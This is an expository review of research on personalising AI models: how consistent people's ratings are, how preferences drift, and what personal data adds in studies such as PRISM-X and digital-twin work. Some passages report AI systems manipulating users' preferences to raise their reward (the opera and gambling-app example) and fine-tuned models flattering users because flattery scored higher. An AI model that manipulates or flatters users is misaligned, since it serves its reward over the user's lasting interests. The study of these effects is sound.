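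Under their formula, the importance of this effect depends on the number of ratings, N. If every rating has the same noise σ, the measured error of a perfect system varies between rounds with a standard deviation of about σ/√(2N). The test data of the Netflix Prize, a public contest to improve film recommendations, had 2.8 million ratings, so the variation was negligible. With fifty ratings from a single user, the standard deviation is about a tenth of the barrier. A developer who compares two personal assistants on one person's data may therefore find that a small advantage disappears when that person answers again.

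The magic barrier limits how accurately a system can predict a person's next rating, but an assistant usually has a different job, such as choosing something for her to watch. If her ratings of a film vary randomly around an average of 3.5, that average is all the assistant needs to know about her opinion of the film. The noise lowers its measured accuracy without making its recommendations worse. But if her ratings vary with her mood, the assistant could choose better by finding out what mood she is in.

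### Rating the same AI response again

Inconsistent ratings also turn up in the data that developers use to train language models. Ghafouri and colleagues searched two datasets for pairs of ratings that one person had given to the same or very similar material. The datasets were PRISM, the collection of rated conversations, and PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful requests were on a scale of 0 to 100. They counted a gap of at least 15 points as an inconsistency and found one in 20% of 683 pairs in PRISM and 36% of 673 pairs in PluriHarms. The median PRISM participant was inconsistent on 56% of pairs, so far above the overall 20% that the people who supplied the most pairs must have been much more consistent than the rest.

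PRISM contained 44 inconsistent cases in which the request and the response were identical. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of them as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. In one non-attitude case, a person scored the reply to "Hello" 10, then 50, then 100. In one constructed-preference case, a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model received scores of 87 and 54. The answer could seem balanced on one day and evasive on another. In four more cases the person had apparently misread the response or misunderstood the task, and the remaining one seemed to reflect a genuine opinion that had not yet settled.

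These proportions describe only cases that the researchers had already selected for being inconsistent, so they don't mean that most ratings in PRISM are non-attitudes. The researchers also classified the cases largely by content. They assumed nobody could have a real preference about a greeting, so an inconsistent score for one automatically counted as a non-attitude. But the scores could have differed because PRISM's participants rated several models' answers side by side, and a plain greeting may deserve a lower score next to a charming one.

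PluriHarms compared the harm scores each person gave to requests that meant the same thing but were worded differently. In 71% of pairs, the two scores were within 15 points of each other, but in 17% they differed by more than 30. One person gave the maximum score to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and zero to the same request in different technical language. To find out which score was the true one, someone would have to explain to that person what both requests were asking for, because more data of this kind would not show it.

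People with inconsistent scores also rated requests as less harmful, by an average of 13 points. Removing the most inconsistent people reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is not random noise that averages out. But the scale may explain part of the pattern. Anyone who gives every dangerous request 100 will look perfectly consistent and very strict, while someone who uses the middle of the scale has room to vary.

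One recommendation is to check people's answers for consistency in several ways before training on them: asking again later, rewording the question, changing the order of the options and asking about related cases. These checks can't detect a person who always takes "helpful" to mean "comforting" when the question meant "informative". This is a serious problem for a model trained on many people's pooled answers. It matters much less for an assistant that serves only that person, as long as they use the word the same way in their instructions.

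### What 68% agreement implies

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a direct test of this stability. Participants compared pairs of responses to their own past ChatGPT requests. In each pair, only one response drew on personal information about them. Three days later, ten of the participants judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response in 51 cases, a test–retest agreement of 68%.

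The highest accuracy that any assistant could reach with these people is not necessarily 68%. Suppose that every pair is equally noisy, and that a person makes her usual choice with probability p each time. Her two answers agree if she makes the usual choice both times or neither time, so

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

Suppose a person answers a question with two options twice, independently choosing her usual option with probability 0.8 each time. The probability that her two answers match is 0.64 + 0.04, or 0.68. An assistant that knew her usual choices would correctly predict 80% of her answers.

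Suppose instead that she always gives the same answer to some pairs and chooses at random for the rest. If a share f of the pairs is fixed, agreement is f + (1 − f)/2, which equals 68% when f is 36%. An assistant can at best get all the fixed pairs right and half of the others, which is also 68%.

Any other pattern gives a ceiling between these two. Let m be the chance of the more likely answer to a pair, and let d = 2m − 1, so that d is 0 for a coin flip and 1 for a fixed answer. Agreement depends on the average of d², and the best possible accuracy depends on the average of d. If agreement is 68%, the average of d² is 0.36. The average of d is highest, at 0.6, when d is the same for every pair, and lowest, at 0.36, when every pair is either fixed or a coin flip.

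Whether more data would help depends on which pattern is closer to the truth. If all pairs are equally noisy, asking her about each pair three times and taking the majority raises the chance of finding her usual choice from 80% to 90%. If 64% of the pairs are coin flips, she has no lasting preference in those pairs, and an assistant can ignore them.

Asking a third time would not show which pattern is right, because under both she would give the same answer all three times for 52% of pairs. The expected results differ once she has answered four times. If the pairs are equally noisy, her answers would split three to one for 44% of pairs and two to two for 15%. If they are a mixture, the figures are 32% and 24%. A researcher who counted both kinds of split could distinguish the patterns fairly reliably with 100 to 200 pairs, each judged four times.

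People's own reports of how strongly they feel are a clue to how stable their preferences are, and they take less effort to collect. Participants chose the same response again 74% of the time when they had first called it "much" better, compared with 59% when they had called it "slightly" better. The gap would fit with some choices being closer to random than others, but with so few answers it could easily be due to chance.

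The 68% is based on 75 comparisons, so the plausible range is about 57% to 79%, and probably wider because the comparisons came from only ten people. The figure may also be too low, because participants could answer that two responses were about the same, and such an answer on the repeat counts as a disagreement under the study's definition. In the main part of the study, 18% of answers were ties. If the repeats had the same share, around 13 of the 24 disagreements were ties rather than reversals. Agreement in the remaining cases would then be 82%, and the ceiling would be between 82% and 90%.

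Several methods reached about 60% accuracy on PRISM, which is below even the lowest of these ceilings. PRISM may have a lower ceiling because its participants judged different material, but if their preferences were only as unstable as those in the repeat test, that would explain only part of the shortfall.

### Moral judgements

Even moral judgements, which people take more seriously than their opinions about chatbot responses, can change within two weeks. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. They answered the same questions in ten sessions over two weeks, with only the order of presentation changed. For controversial cases, they changed their answers about 10% to 18% of the time. They did so more often when they found a decision difficult or took longer over it.

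If this means that two answers to the same question differed that often, each answer matched the person's usual one about 90% to 95% of the time, assuming answers were equally noisy in every case. That is higher than the 80% for chatbot responses, but the comparison is rough because ten sessions in two weeks gave people many chances to remember their earlier answers or settle on a rule, such as always choosing the younger patient.

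Following a rule makes a person's answers consistent, but the choice of rule can still be arbitrary, just as an arbitrary first price can anchor the prices someone accepts later. Hesitation may be the most useful signal for an assistant. If someone takes a long time over a moral question and changes her answer the following week, an assistant that has to act on her behalf has good reason to ask her again rather than rely on either answer.

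### Drift and the value of old data

None of these repeat studies lasted long enough to measure drift well, but a simple model shows how drift would affect an assistant's knowledge. In the model, the assistant estimates one preference, such as how spicy a woman likes her food, on a scale where the variance between people is 1. The assistant's error has variance P. Between interactions, her taste takes a small random step with variance q. Each interaction then gives the assistant a reading of her taste, with noise of variance r.

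When P is much smaller than r, a reading lowers it by about P²/r. Drift raises it again by q. The error stops shrinking when the two cancel out:

P²/r = q, so P ≈ √(qr)

Suppose, for illustration, that r = 4 and q = 0.001. The noise in one reading is then twice the typical difference between a person and the average. With one interaction a day, her taste takes a little under three years to move by as much as people typically differ. The assistant's error variance settles at about 0.063.

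If she interacts with the assistant ten times as often, her taste has a tenth as long to change between interactions, so q falls to 0.0001 and the error variance settles at about 0.020. That is about a third of its previous value, whereas ten times as many readings would have reduced it to a tenth if her taste didn't change. The assistant gains about 0.8 bits for each such quantity, half of the 1.7 bits it would gain without drift.

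A longer log adds almost nothing once the error has settled, because the best estimate gives less weight to older readings. With one interaction a day, a reading loses almost two-thirds of its weight every 63 days, so after a year it counts for about 0.3% as much as a new one. A shop would learn hardly more about her current taste for spice from twenty years of her orders than from last year's.

Frequent interaction also helps less than the formula suggests if the noise is not independent. When she has a cold, everything tastes bland, so her reactions to ten meals that week all contain the same error. The assistant would need her reactions from different weeks, but her taste may change over that time.

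Real changes in preference are often sudden. After a move, a birth or a diagnosis, an assistant with a long memory will be wrong for months if it waits for the evidence to build up. One sentence from her, such as "I'm vegetarian now", can correct it at once. Preferences also drift at different speeds. An allergy may last for life, so a ten-year-old note about it is still useful, but a teenager's taste in music may change within a year. An assistant therefore has to learn q as well as the preference, and it can do that only by keeping old data long enough to see what changed.

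An assistant can also mistake a preference that depends on context for one that has changed over time. If someone orders soup every winter and salad every summer, an assistant that discards data after a couple of months will have to relearn the preference for soup each year. Older data would help here, because last winter's orders are a better guide to this winter's than last August's are.

### When the assistant changes the preference

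A person's preferences change on their own, but an assistant can also change them. Cosley and colleagues found that showing people a predicted rating for a film shifted the rating they gave it. An assistant that chooses a person's news, suggests her restaurants and drafts her letters for years has far more influence than a predicted rating.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, model this problem mathematically. In the usual approach, a person has one fixed reward function, and the AI system tries to maximise the total reward. In their model, the reward function can change over time, partly because of the system's actions. They show that a system trained as if preferences were fixed can receive higher rewards for influencing people in ways they may not want.

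For example, suppose a woman enjoys an evening with a thriller at 6 out of 10, so ten of them add up to 60. She enjoys an evening at the opera at only 2 at first, but after four she comes to love it and enjoys each later one at 9. Ten evenings of opera then add up to 62, with 8 from the first four and 54 from the other six. If the assistant counts her enjoyment at the time, it should choose opera. If it uses the preferences she started with, it should choose thrillers, which score 60 to opera's 20. If it uses the preferences she ends with after the operas, opera is clearly the better choice.

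Most people would probably be glad to have learned to love opera. If opera were replaced with a gambling app and the numbers stayed the same, the totals would favour the app just as much, and she would say afterwards that she likes it. But most people would think the assistant had harmed her. The numbers are the same in both cases, so the assistant can't tell the cases apart by measuring her enjoyment more precisely.

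Carroll and colleagues compare eight definitions of what it means for a system to serve someone whose preferences change. Each definition either gives the system a reason to influence her in undesirable ways or makes it too cautious. For example, a rule that always defers to her original preferences would protect her from the gambling app but would also keep her from coming to like opera. They conclude that there may be no straightforward solution.

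This affects how preferences can be measured as well as the ethics. Calculating preference information requires that there be a fact about what a person's preferences are. If her preferences depend on what the assistant does next, she has a different set for each course it might take, and no one can tell from her data which set it should try to learn. An assistant could also become more accurate by making her easier to predict. If it only suggests the same three restaurants, she may come to want one of them, and its predictions will improve although it has learned nothing about where she would otherwise have liked to eat.

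## What personal data has improved in tests with real people

An assistant that correctly predicts 70% of a woman's choices may know her well, or it may only know what most people choose. To find out, a researcher can test two models on choices that neither has seen: a strong pooled model, and a model that has her own data as well. The researcher also needs to know how often she repeats her own choices. The share of the gap that her data closes is

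share closed = (accuracy with her data − pooled accuracy) / (her consistency − pooled accuracy)

Suppose the pooled model predicts a person's choices correctly 65% of the time, the personal model does so 70% of the time, and she makes the same choice when asked again 80% of the time. Measured against her own consistency, her data has closed a third of the gap. A model that knew her usual choices could still be right more than 80% of the time.

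The measured gain from personal data also depends on how good the pooled model is. A person's ratings may show that she likes clear answers, but nearly everyone does, and a good pooled model would already predict that. If the pooled model is weak, adding her data would improve predictions even though the preference isn't particular to her.

### PRISM's participants, two years later

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested personalised models on the people whose preferences had trained them. These people had rated language models' answers for the PRISM dataset in 2023. Two years later, 530 of the original 1,500 returned, from 52 countries, and compared four models without knowing which was which.

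The generic model was Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, used without changes. The pooled model was the same model trained further on everyone's PRISM ratings. The personally tuned model was also trained on everyone's ratings, but it learned a short numerical code for each participant, which it received before each request. As in low-rank reward models, every code was a weighted mix of patterns that all users shared. The fourth model had no extra training, but its instructions included a profile of the participant, with either demographic facts alone or those facts plus GPT-4o's summary of their past preferences.

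Each participant held conversations on four subjects: anything they liked, their values, something controversial and their emotional wellbeing. They typed one request, saw an answer from each of four models and chose a favourite. Then they talked to all four for at least two minutes, ranked them and rated each out of 100.

Participants chose the personally tuned model in 31.8% of opening trials, the pooled model in 28.5%, the generic model in 22.0%, and the model with a profile in 17.7%. If they had chosen between only the top two, and the other votes had split in the same proportion, the personally tuned model would have won about 53% of the time.

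After the conversations, participants rated the personally tuned model 5.78 points above the generic one. They rated the pooled model, which was trained on everyone's ratings together, 4.33 points above the generic one, so pooled training accounted for three-quarters of the improvement. The 1.46-point gap between the personal and pooled models was statistically significant. The difference in opening choices narrowly missed significance after a correction for multiple comparisons, and the final rankings showed no clear difference between the two models.

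Kirk and colleagues suggest that the pooled model may have done so well because people who make similar requests tend to want similar answers, so the model can adapt to a request without knowing who sent it. Someone who asks about grief probably wants a gentler reply than someone who asks about tax, whatever their general tastes.

Answer length complicates these results. The odds that a participant would choose an opening answer rose by 57% with each additional 100 characters. The personally tuned and pooled models both averaged 355 characters, the generic model 306 and the model with a profile 262. After an adjustment for length, the personally tuned model still had a significant lead over the generic one, while the pooled model's lead shrank more. Longer answers in general can't explain the gap between the personally tuned and pooled models, since their average lengths were the same. The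 personally tuned model may have given longer answers to people who like them, but that would itself be successful personalisation.

Length also explains most of why the model with a profile did poorly. Kirk and colleagues point out that they used small models and did not optimise their instructions, so a profile might help a more capable assistant.

Higher ratings don't always mean that a model serves someone's lasting preferences. The extra training made both models more likely to flatter and agree with people, and participants rated such answers higher. A compliment may please someone in the moment but conflict with a lasting preference, such as wanting to be told when they are wrong.

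Changes in participants' preferences over the two years don't seem to explain why the personal codes helped so little. When participants reread the descriptions of their ideal AI they wrote in 2023, 92% agreed that the descriptions still reflected their preferences. Just under half made changes when given the chance, mostly small ones. But people can easily agree with their own general statements, and their more specific tastes could have changed without making the descriptions wrong.

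### Behaviour, self-consistency and simulated users

Kirk and colleagues also recorded which model participants spoke to first and how much they typed to each one. These signals identified the same favourite as participants' explicit judgements in only 30% to 39% of cases, compared with the 25% expected by chance among four models. Participants' ratings and the prices they said they would pay for each model agreed 72% of the time. An assistant that learned only from how much someone types would often pick the wrong favourite, perhaps because people also type a lot when they have to correct something.

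Even explicit judgements did not always agree. Participants ranked their highest-rated model first 68.8% of the time. This figure measures self-consistency within a single session, where both judgements concerned the same conversations. Test–retest agreement after two weeks might well have been lower.

The researchers used the 68.8% as a ceiling for simulated users. GPT-4o played each participant, using their demographics and their own descriptions of themselves and their ideal AI. When it read the participant's real conversations, it picked the same favourite as the participant 40.1% of the time. When it held its own conversations with the models, agreement fell to 32.3%, which is little better than chance. Overall, the simulated users ranked the four models in roughly the right order, so they can help a developer find the most popular model, but they are much less useful for testing whether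 a method has learned one person's tastes. PReF and CAPE were tested mainly on simulated users, so real people may benefit less than the results suggest.

*PRISM-X* compared how much people liked each model. A separate analysis of the original PRISM ratings measured how well personal data predicts people's choices, which *PRISM-X* did not measure.

### What six conversations add

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed 29,347 ratings from 1,396 PRISM participants, who had a median of six conversations each. Their pooled model predicted ratings from features of an answer, such as its length, its formatting and how closely it matched the request, and from which language model had written it. Each feature's weight was the same for every participant. The pooled model correctly predicted which of two answers to the same request a participant had rated higher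 in 65.8% of pairs.

Adding personal information barely changed accuracy. The participant's written feedback on other conversations raised it by 0.13 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.02 to 0.24. A record of which language models they usually liked raised it by the same amount, but the interval included zero. Weights fitted to the participant's past ratings made no detectable difference, and demographic facts lowered accuracy by 0.55 points. Replacing the pooled model with a more flexible one, without any personal information, raised accuracy by 1.11 points.

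The best personal information provided about 0.001 bits per comparison, assuming that each answer was equally likely to be preferred and that errors were symmetrical. At that rate, reducing uncertainty by one bit would take roughly 800 comparisons.

Yet the participants did have different tastes, especially over length. The average weight on length was 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.17 between people. If these weights follow a bell curve, about 9% of people prefer the shorter of two otherwise equal answers, and a pooled model that favours length will serve them badly.

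It was hard to identify those people. Chen and colleagues split each participant's conversations into random halves and estimated the weights separately from each half. Across the features, the two estimates had an average correlation of only 0.021. To check whether the differences between participants were an illusion, the researchers simulated participants who did differ by the estimated amounts and rated the same number of answers. The correlations were just as low, with a maximum of 0.044 for length, so six conversations were too few to measure someone's taste in length even when the taste was real.

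This correlation allows a rough estimate of how much the ratings reveal. A standard formula for predicting the reliability of a longer test implies that, with all six conversations, about 8% of the variation in the estimated length weights would reflect real differences between people. If the weights follow a bell curve, the ratings would provide about 0.06 bits of information about one person's length weight. The analysis covered twelve features, and length was the easiest to measure, so all twelve together would provide less than 1 bit per person. Getting half a bit about length alone would take around 65 conversations, with nearly four rated answers in each.

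### Why the film figure gives a different answer

A simpler calculation gives a much larger amount of information. PRISM contains 68,371 ratings, or about 46 per person. If each rating carried 0.8 bits, as film ratings do, a participant would have supplied about 36 bits. A description with six weights at 3 bits each takes only 18 bits, so the ratings should have been enough to personalise a model reasonably well.

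The film figure may not transfer to ratings of AI answers. It measures information about a person's opinion of one film, which she may hold for years. A PRISM rating concerns one short answer to one request, and an assistant needs to use it to predict what she will prefer on her next request. If she gives a low score to an answer about rent control, the answer may have been wrong, or she may have disagreed with it. Only a small part of the score reflects a general taste, such as a dislike of bullet points. The film figure also includes agreement that the population prior would have predicted. PRISM's ratings contain overlapping information too, because participants scored up to four answers side by side and each score probably depended on the others.

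The number of usable bits could also be higher than the estimate of less than 1 bit. The 0.8 bits is a lower bound, and PRISM's slider had 100 positions, so a rating could carry more information about the answer in front of the participant. The estimate covers only twelve features and one way of estimating the weights. Still, the small gains in accuracy suggest that the number of usable bits is far below 36.

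### Requests that reveal more than priorities

Before their conversations, PRISM participants used sliders to rate the importance of qualities such as factuality, helpfulness and creativity. People who gave a quality high priority tended to favour language models that other participants perceived as strong on it. But their relative priorities did not predict how much weight they gave to response length, the feature most strongly linked to ratings in the analysis.

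None of the sliders covered length, and some did little to distinguish participants. On average, participants rated the importance of factuality at 89 out of 100 and helpfulness at 90.

Participants revealed more when they complained about particular answers. Those who asked for shorter answers in other conversations gave length less weight in their ratings, and those who asked for longer ones gave it more. This held when Chen and colleagues used only requests from earlier conversations, so an assistant could have used those requests to predict later ratings.

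Software rules detected requests for shorter answers from 7% of participants and for longer ones from 24%. An independent reader's check suggested that the rules missed about four in five such requests, so better software might get more from the same feedback. The researchers did not test whether asking people directly about length would work as well, but "Do you want shorter answers?" seems a better question for an assistant to ask than "How important is helpfulness?"

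### Two-hour interviews

Personal data helped far more when there was a lot of it and it covered the subjects of the questions. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues had an AI voice interviewer question 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. The participants talked about their childhoods, families, work and views on society, and the transcripts averaged 6,491 words. The participants then answered the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and circumstances, and played games with real money. They repeated the survey and games two weeks later.

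The researchers have since revised the study, using Claude Opus 5.5 to predict each person's survey answers. Always choosing the most common answer was right 59.3% of the time, and the model did only slightly better, at 60.4%, when given demographic facts. Its accuracy was 69.4% with the interview and 72.8% with both the interview and the person's answers to other survey questions. Participants repeated their own answers 79.5% of the time.

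Personal data still improved predictions over a stronger baseline. Park and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen3.5-27B, on other participants' answers to the same questions it had to predict. The model was right 62.2% of the time when it had only demographic facts, and 75.2% when it was trained on and given interviews and survey answers. This gain closed three-quarters of the gap between the baseline's accuracy and how consistently people repeated their own answers.

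The interviews helped partly because they covered many of the same topics as the survey. After the researchers removed 27 survey questions that closely resembled interview questions, the interviews still contained the answers to about one in ten of the remaining questions and some basis for inferring the answers to about four in ten. For example, a participant who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. Many of these answers were facts or political opinions, so the result doesn't show that an interview would help an assistant choose between two drafts of a letter.

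A much shorter interview might have been nearly as useful. With a random fifth of the transcript, equivalent to 24 minutes, the model got 67.1% of answers right, keeping three-quarters of the whole interview's gain over demographic facts. At one bit per character, that fifth contains about 6,500 bits, only a small part of which can have mattered for the survey.

The interviews did not improve predictions of how much money people shared with or entrusted to others in the games. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.29 with the interview and survey answers, 0.27 with demographic facts and 0.28 when predicting the average choice for everyone. When participants played again two weeks later, their choices differed from their first ones by 0.21 on average, so there was room for improvement. People's descriptions of themselves may be of little use for predicting what they do when money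 is at stake, but Park and colleagues also found that the models behaved more like calculating economic agents than the participants did.

Three of the researchers co-founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of this kind, and a fourth owns shares in it. They designed the study and collected the data before the company existed, but revised the paper afterwards.

### Digital twins

*Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes a digital twin as a model built from one person's real responses to answer new questions as that person would. To collect data for such twins, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) asked 2,058 Americans 500 questions about personality, reasoning, money and other subjects in *Twin-2K-500*. Each person spent almost two and a half hours answering, including a later session that repeated some of the questions.

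Toubia and colleagues gave a language model most of a person's answers and had it predict the rest. The predictions scored 71.7%. When people answered the same questions again, they scored 81.7%, so the researchers report that the model was 88% as accurate as the people themselves. Random guessing scored 59.2%, which is 72% by the same calculation, because the scoring gave partial credit for close answers. The study had no baseline that used only demographic facts, so we can't tell how much the hundreds of other answers added.

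Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) provided that baseline in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They invited the same participants to 19 new studies, on subjects such as hiring by algorithm and sharing news articles. Twins given all of a person's earlier answers scored 74.8%. Twins given only 14 demographic facts scored 74.6%, and the same language model scored 73.4% with no information about the person. Several hundred answers on other subjects therefore raised the score by 0.2 percentage points over demographic facts alone, which was not a significant difference.

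The extra answers did improve the twins' predictions of how people differed from one another. The average correlation between twins' and people's answers was 0.197 with all the data, 0.145 with demographic facts and 0.080 with no personal data. Correlation can rise while accuracy stays the same. Peng and colleagues give the example of two people with similar demographics who rate a feeling 2 and 4 out of 7. Demographic twins might answer 3 for both. Full twins might answer 3 and 5, which puts the two people in the right order, but each prediction is still off by one point.

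If answers follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.197 corresponds to about 0.03 bits of information per answer, compared with 0.015 for the demographic twins. This small gain may not help an assistant that serves one person, because knowing that she likes jazz more than her neighbour does doesn't show whether she would rather listen to jazz or the news.

On average, a twin's answers were also closer to those of the model with no personal data than to those of the person it was meant to imitate. Newer models, including Gemini 3 Pro, had the same problem. In the interview study, however, the model with interviews and survey answers agreed with the person 73% of the time and with a version that had no personal data 64% of the time. The results probably differ because the interviews and the survey covered similar subjects, while the new studies tested the twins on unfamiliar ones. The interviews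 did not help in the games either, which is consistent with this explanation.

### Facebook likes and proactive assistants

Older research used people's behaviour instead of their answers. In 2015 the psychologists Wu Youyou, Michal Kosinski and David Stillwell reported that software could judge people's personalities from their Facebook likes more accurately than their friends could. The software's judgements of five traits had an average correlation of 0.56 with people's own questionnaire scores, compared with 0.49 for judgements by people who knew them. The software needed about ten likes to do better than a colleague and about 300 to match a spouse.

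A correlation of 0.56 corresponds to about 0.27 bits per trait if the scores follow a bell curve, or 1.4 bits in total for five unrelated traits. Some of that information was probably about age and sex, which a demographic baseline would include. Personality is also only indirect evidence of preferences, so an assistant that knows a traveller is outgoing still has to work out whether she wants a hotel with a bar.

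*After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (Xuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested an assistant that offers help without waiting for a request. It learned from simulated people when to interrupt, how much to do on its own and how to phrase its suggestions. When 34 real participants compared its responses with those of an ordinary assistant, they preferred its responses 62% of the time. But those responses had not been personalised for the participants, so the result shows the benefit of better general training.

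In a second test, the same people gave feedback over ten interactions with one of three assistants. One adapted after each round, one kept settings based on the population average, and one alternated between the two. People with the adaptive assistant reported more satisfaction and trust. The fixed assistant was a suitable baseline, but each group had only about eleven people, and Xuan and colleagues treat the results as descriptive. Participants may also have liked seeing that their feedback had an effect, even if the suggestions suited them no better.

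The tasks and scoring in these studies differ too much for their accuracies to be comparable, but each study can show how much personal data added to its own baseline:

| Study | Personal data | Task | Baseline | With personal data | People's own consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | About 46 ratings | Being the favourite of four models | 28.5% (pooled model) | 31.8% | No comparable figure |
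| Chen and colleagues | About six conversations | Predicting the preferred answer | 65.8% (pooled model) | 65.9% | No figure |
| Park and colleagues | Two-hour interview and survey answers | Predicting survey answers | 62.2% (trained model with demographics) | 75.2% | 79.5% |
| Toubia and colleagues | About 400 answers | Predicting other answers | 59.2% (random guessing) | 71.7% | 81.7% |
| Peng and colleagues | Over 500 answers | Predicting answers in new studies | 74.6% (demographics) | 74.8% | No figure |

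### Too little data or too little to find

The gains on PRISM may be small because researchers had too little data about each person, or because people judge AI answers too similarly for personal data to matter.

The simulation by Chen and colleagues is good evidence for the first explanation, because it shows that real differences would have been nearly undetectable after six conversations. More conversations might reveal them. A regular user could have 65 conversations in a few months, but she would be unlikely to rate four answers in each one, so the assistant would have to learn the rest from her requests and complaints.

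A user might object to how an assistant collects more data about her. Participants in *PRISM-X* rated the acceptability of methods that learn from explicit ratings and statements at 74 out of 100 on average, compared with 53 for methods that infer preferences from things such as chat history or demographics.

A shortage of data is a less convincing explanation for the results of Eldagla and colleagues on Community Alignment, where individual weights hardly helped even with a couple of hundred comparisons per person. Those results fit the second explanation, although the reward model behind the weights may have missed individual differences. The success of the pooled model in *PRISM-X* fits it too. The digital twins had even more data about each person and gained almost nothing on new subjects, even though people's answers varied more than the twins' did. So a small gain can also mean that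 the data covers the wrong subjects or that the model uses it poorly.

Social attitudes clearly vary a lot from person to person. Participants in the interview study repeated their own survey answers 79.5% of the time, while the most common answer matched theirs only 59.3% of the time. Nobody has good equivalents of these two figures for preferences among AI answers. PRISM can't provide them because its participants wrote their own requests and so rarely judged the same answers.

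A researcher could measure how often people agree with themselves and with each other by showing many people the same few hundred pairs of answers, then showing them the same pairs again a few weeks later. If the two rates were nearly equal, an assistant would have little to learn from people's ratings. If people agreed with themselves much more often, the differences between them would be real, and the researcher could then measure how many ratings an assistant needs to find them.
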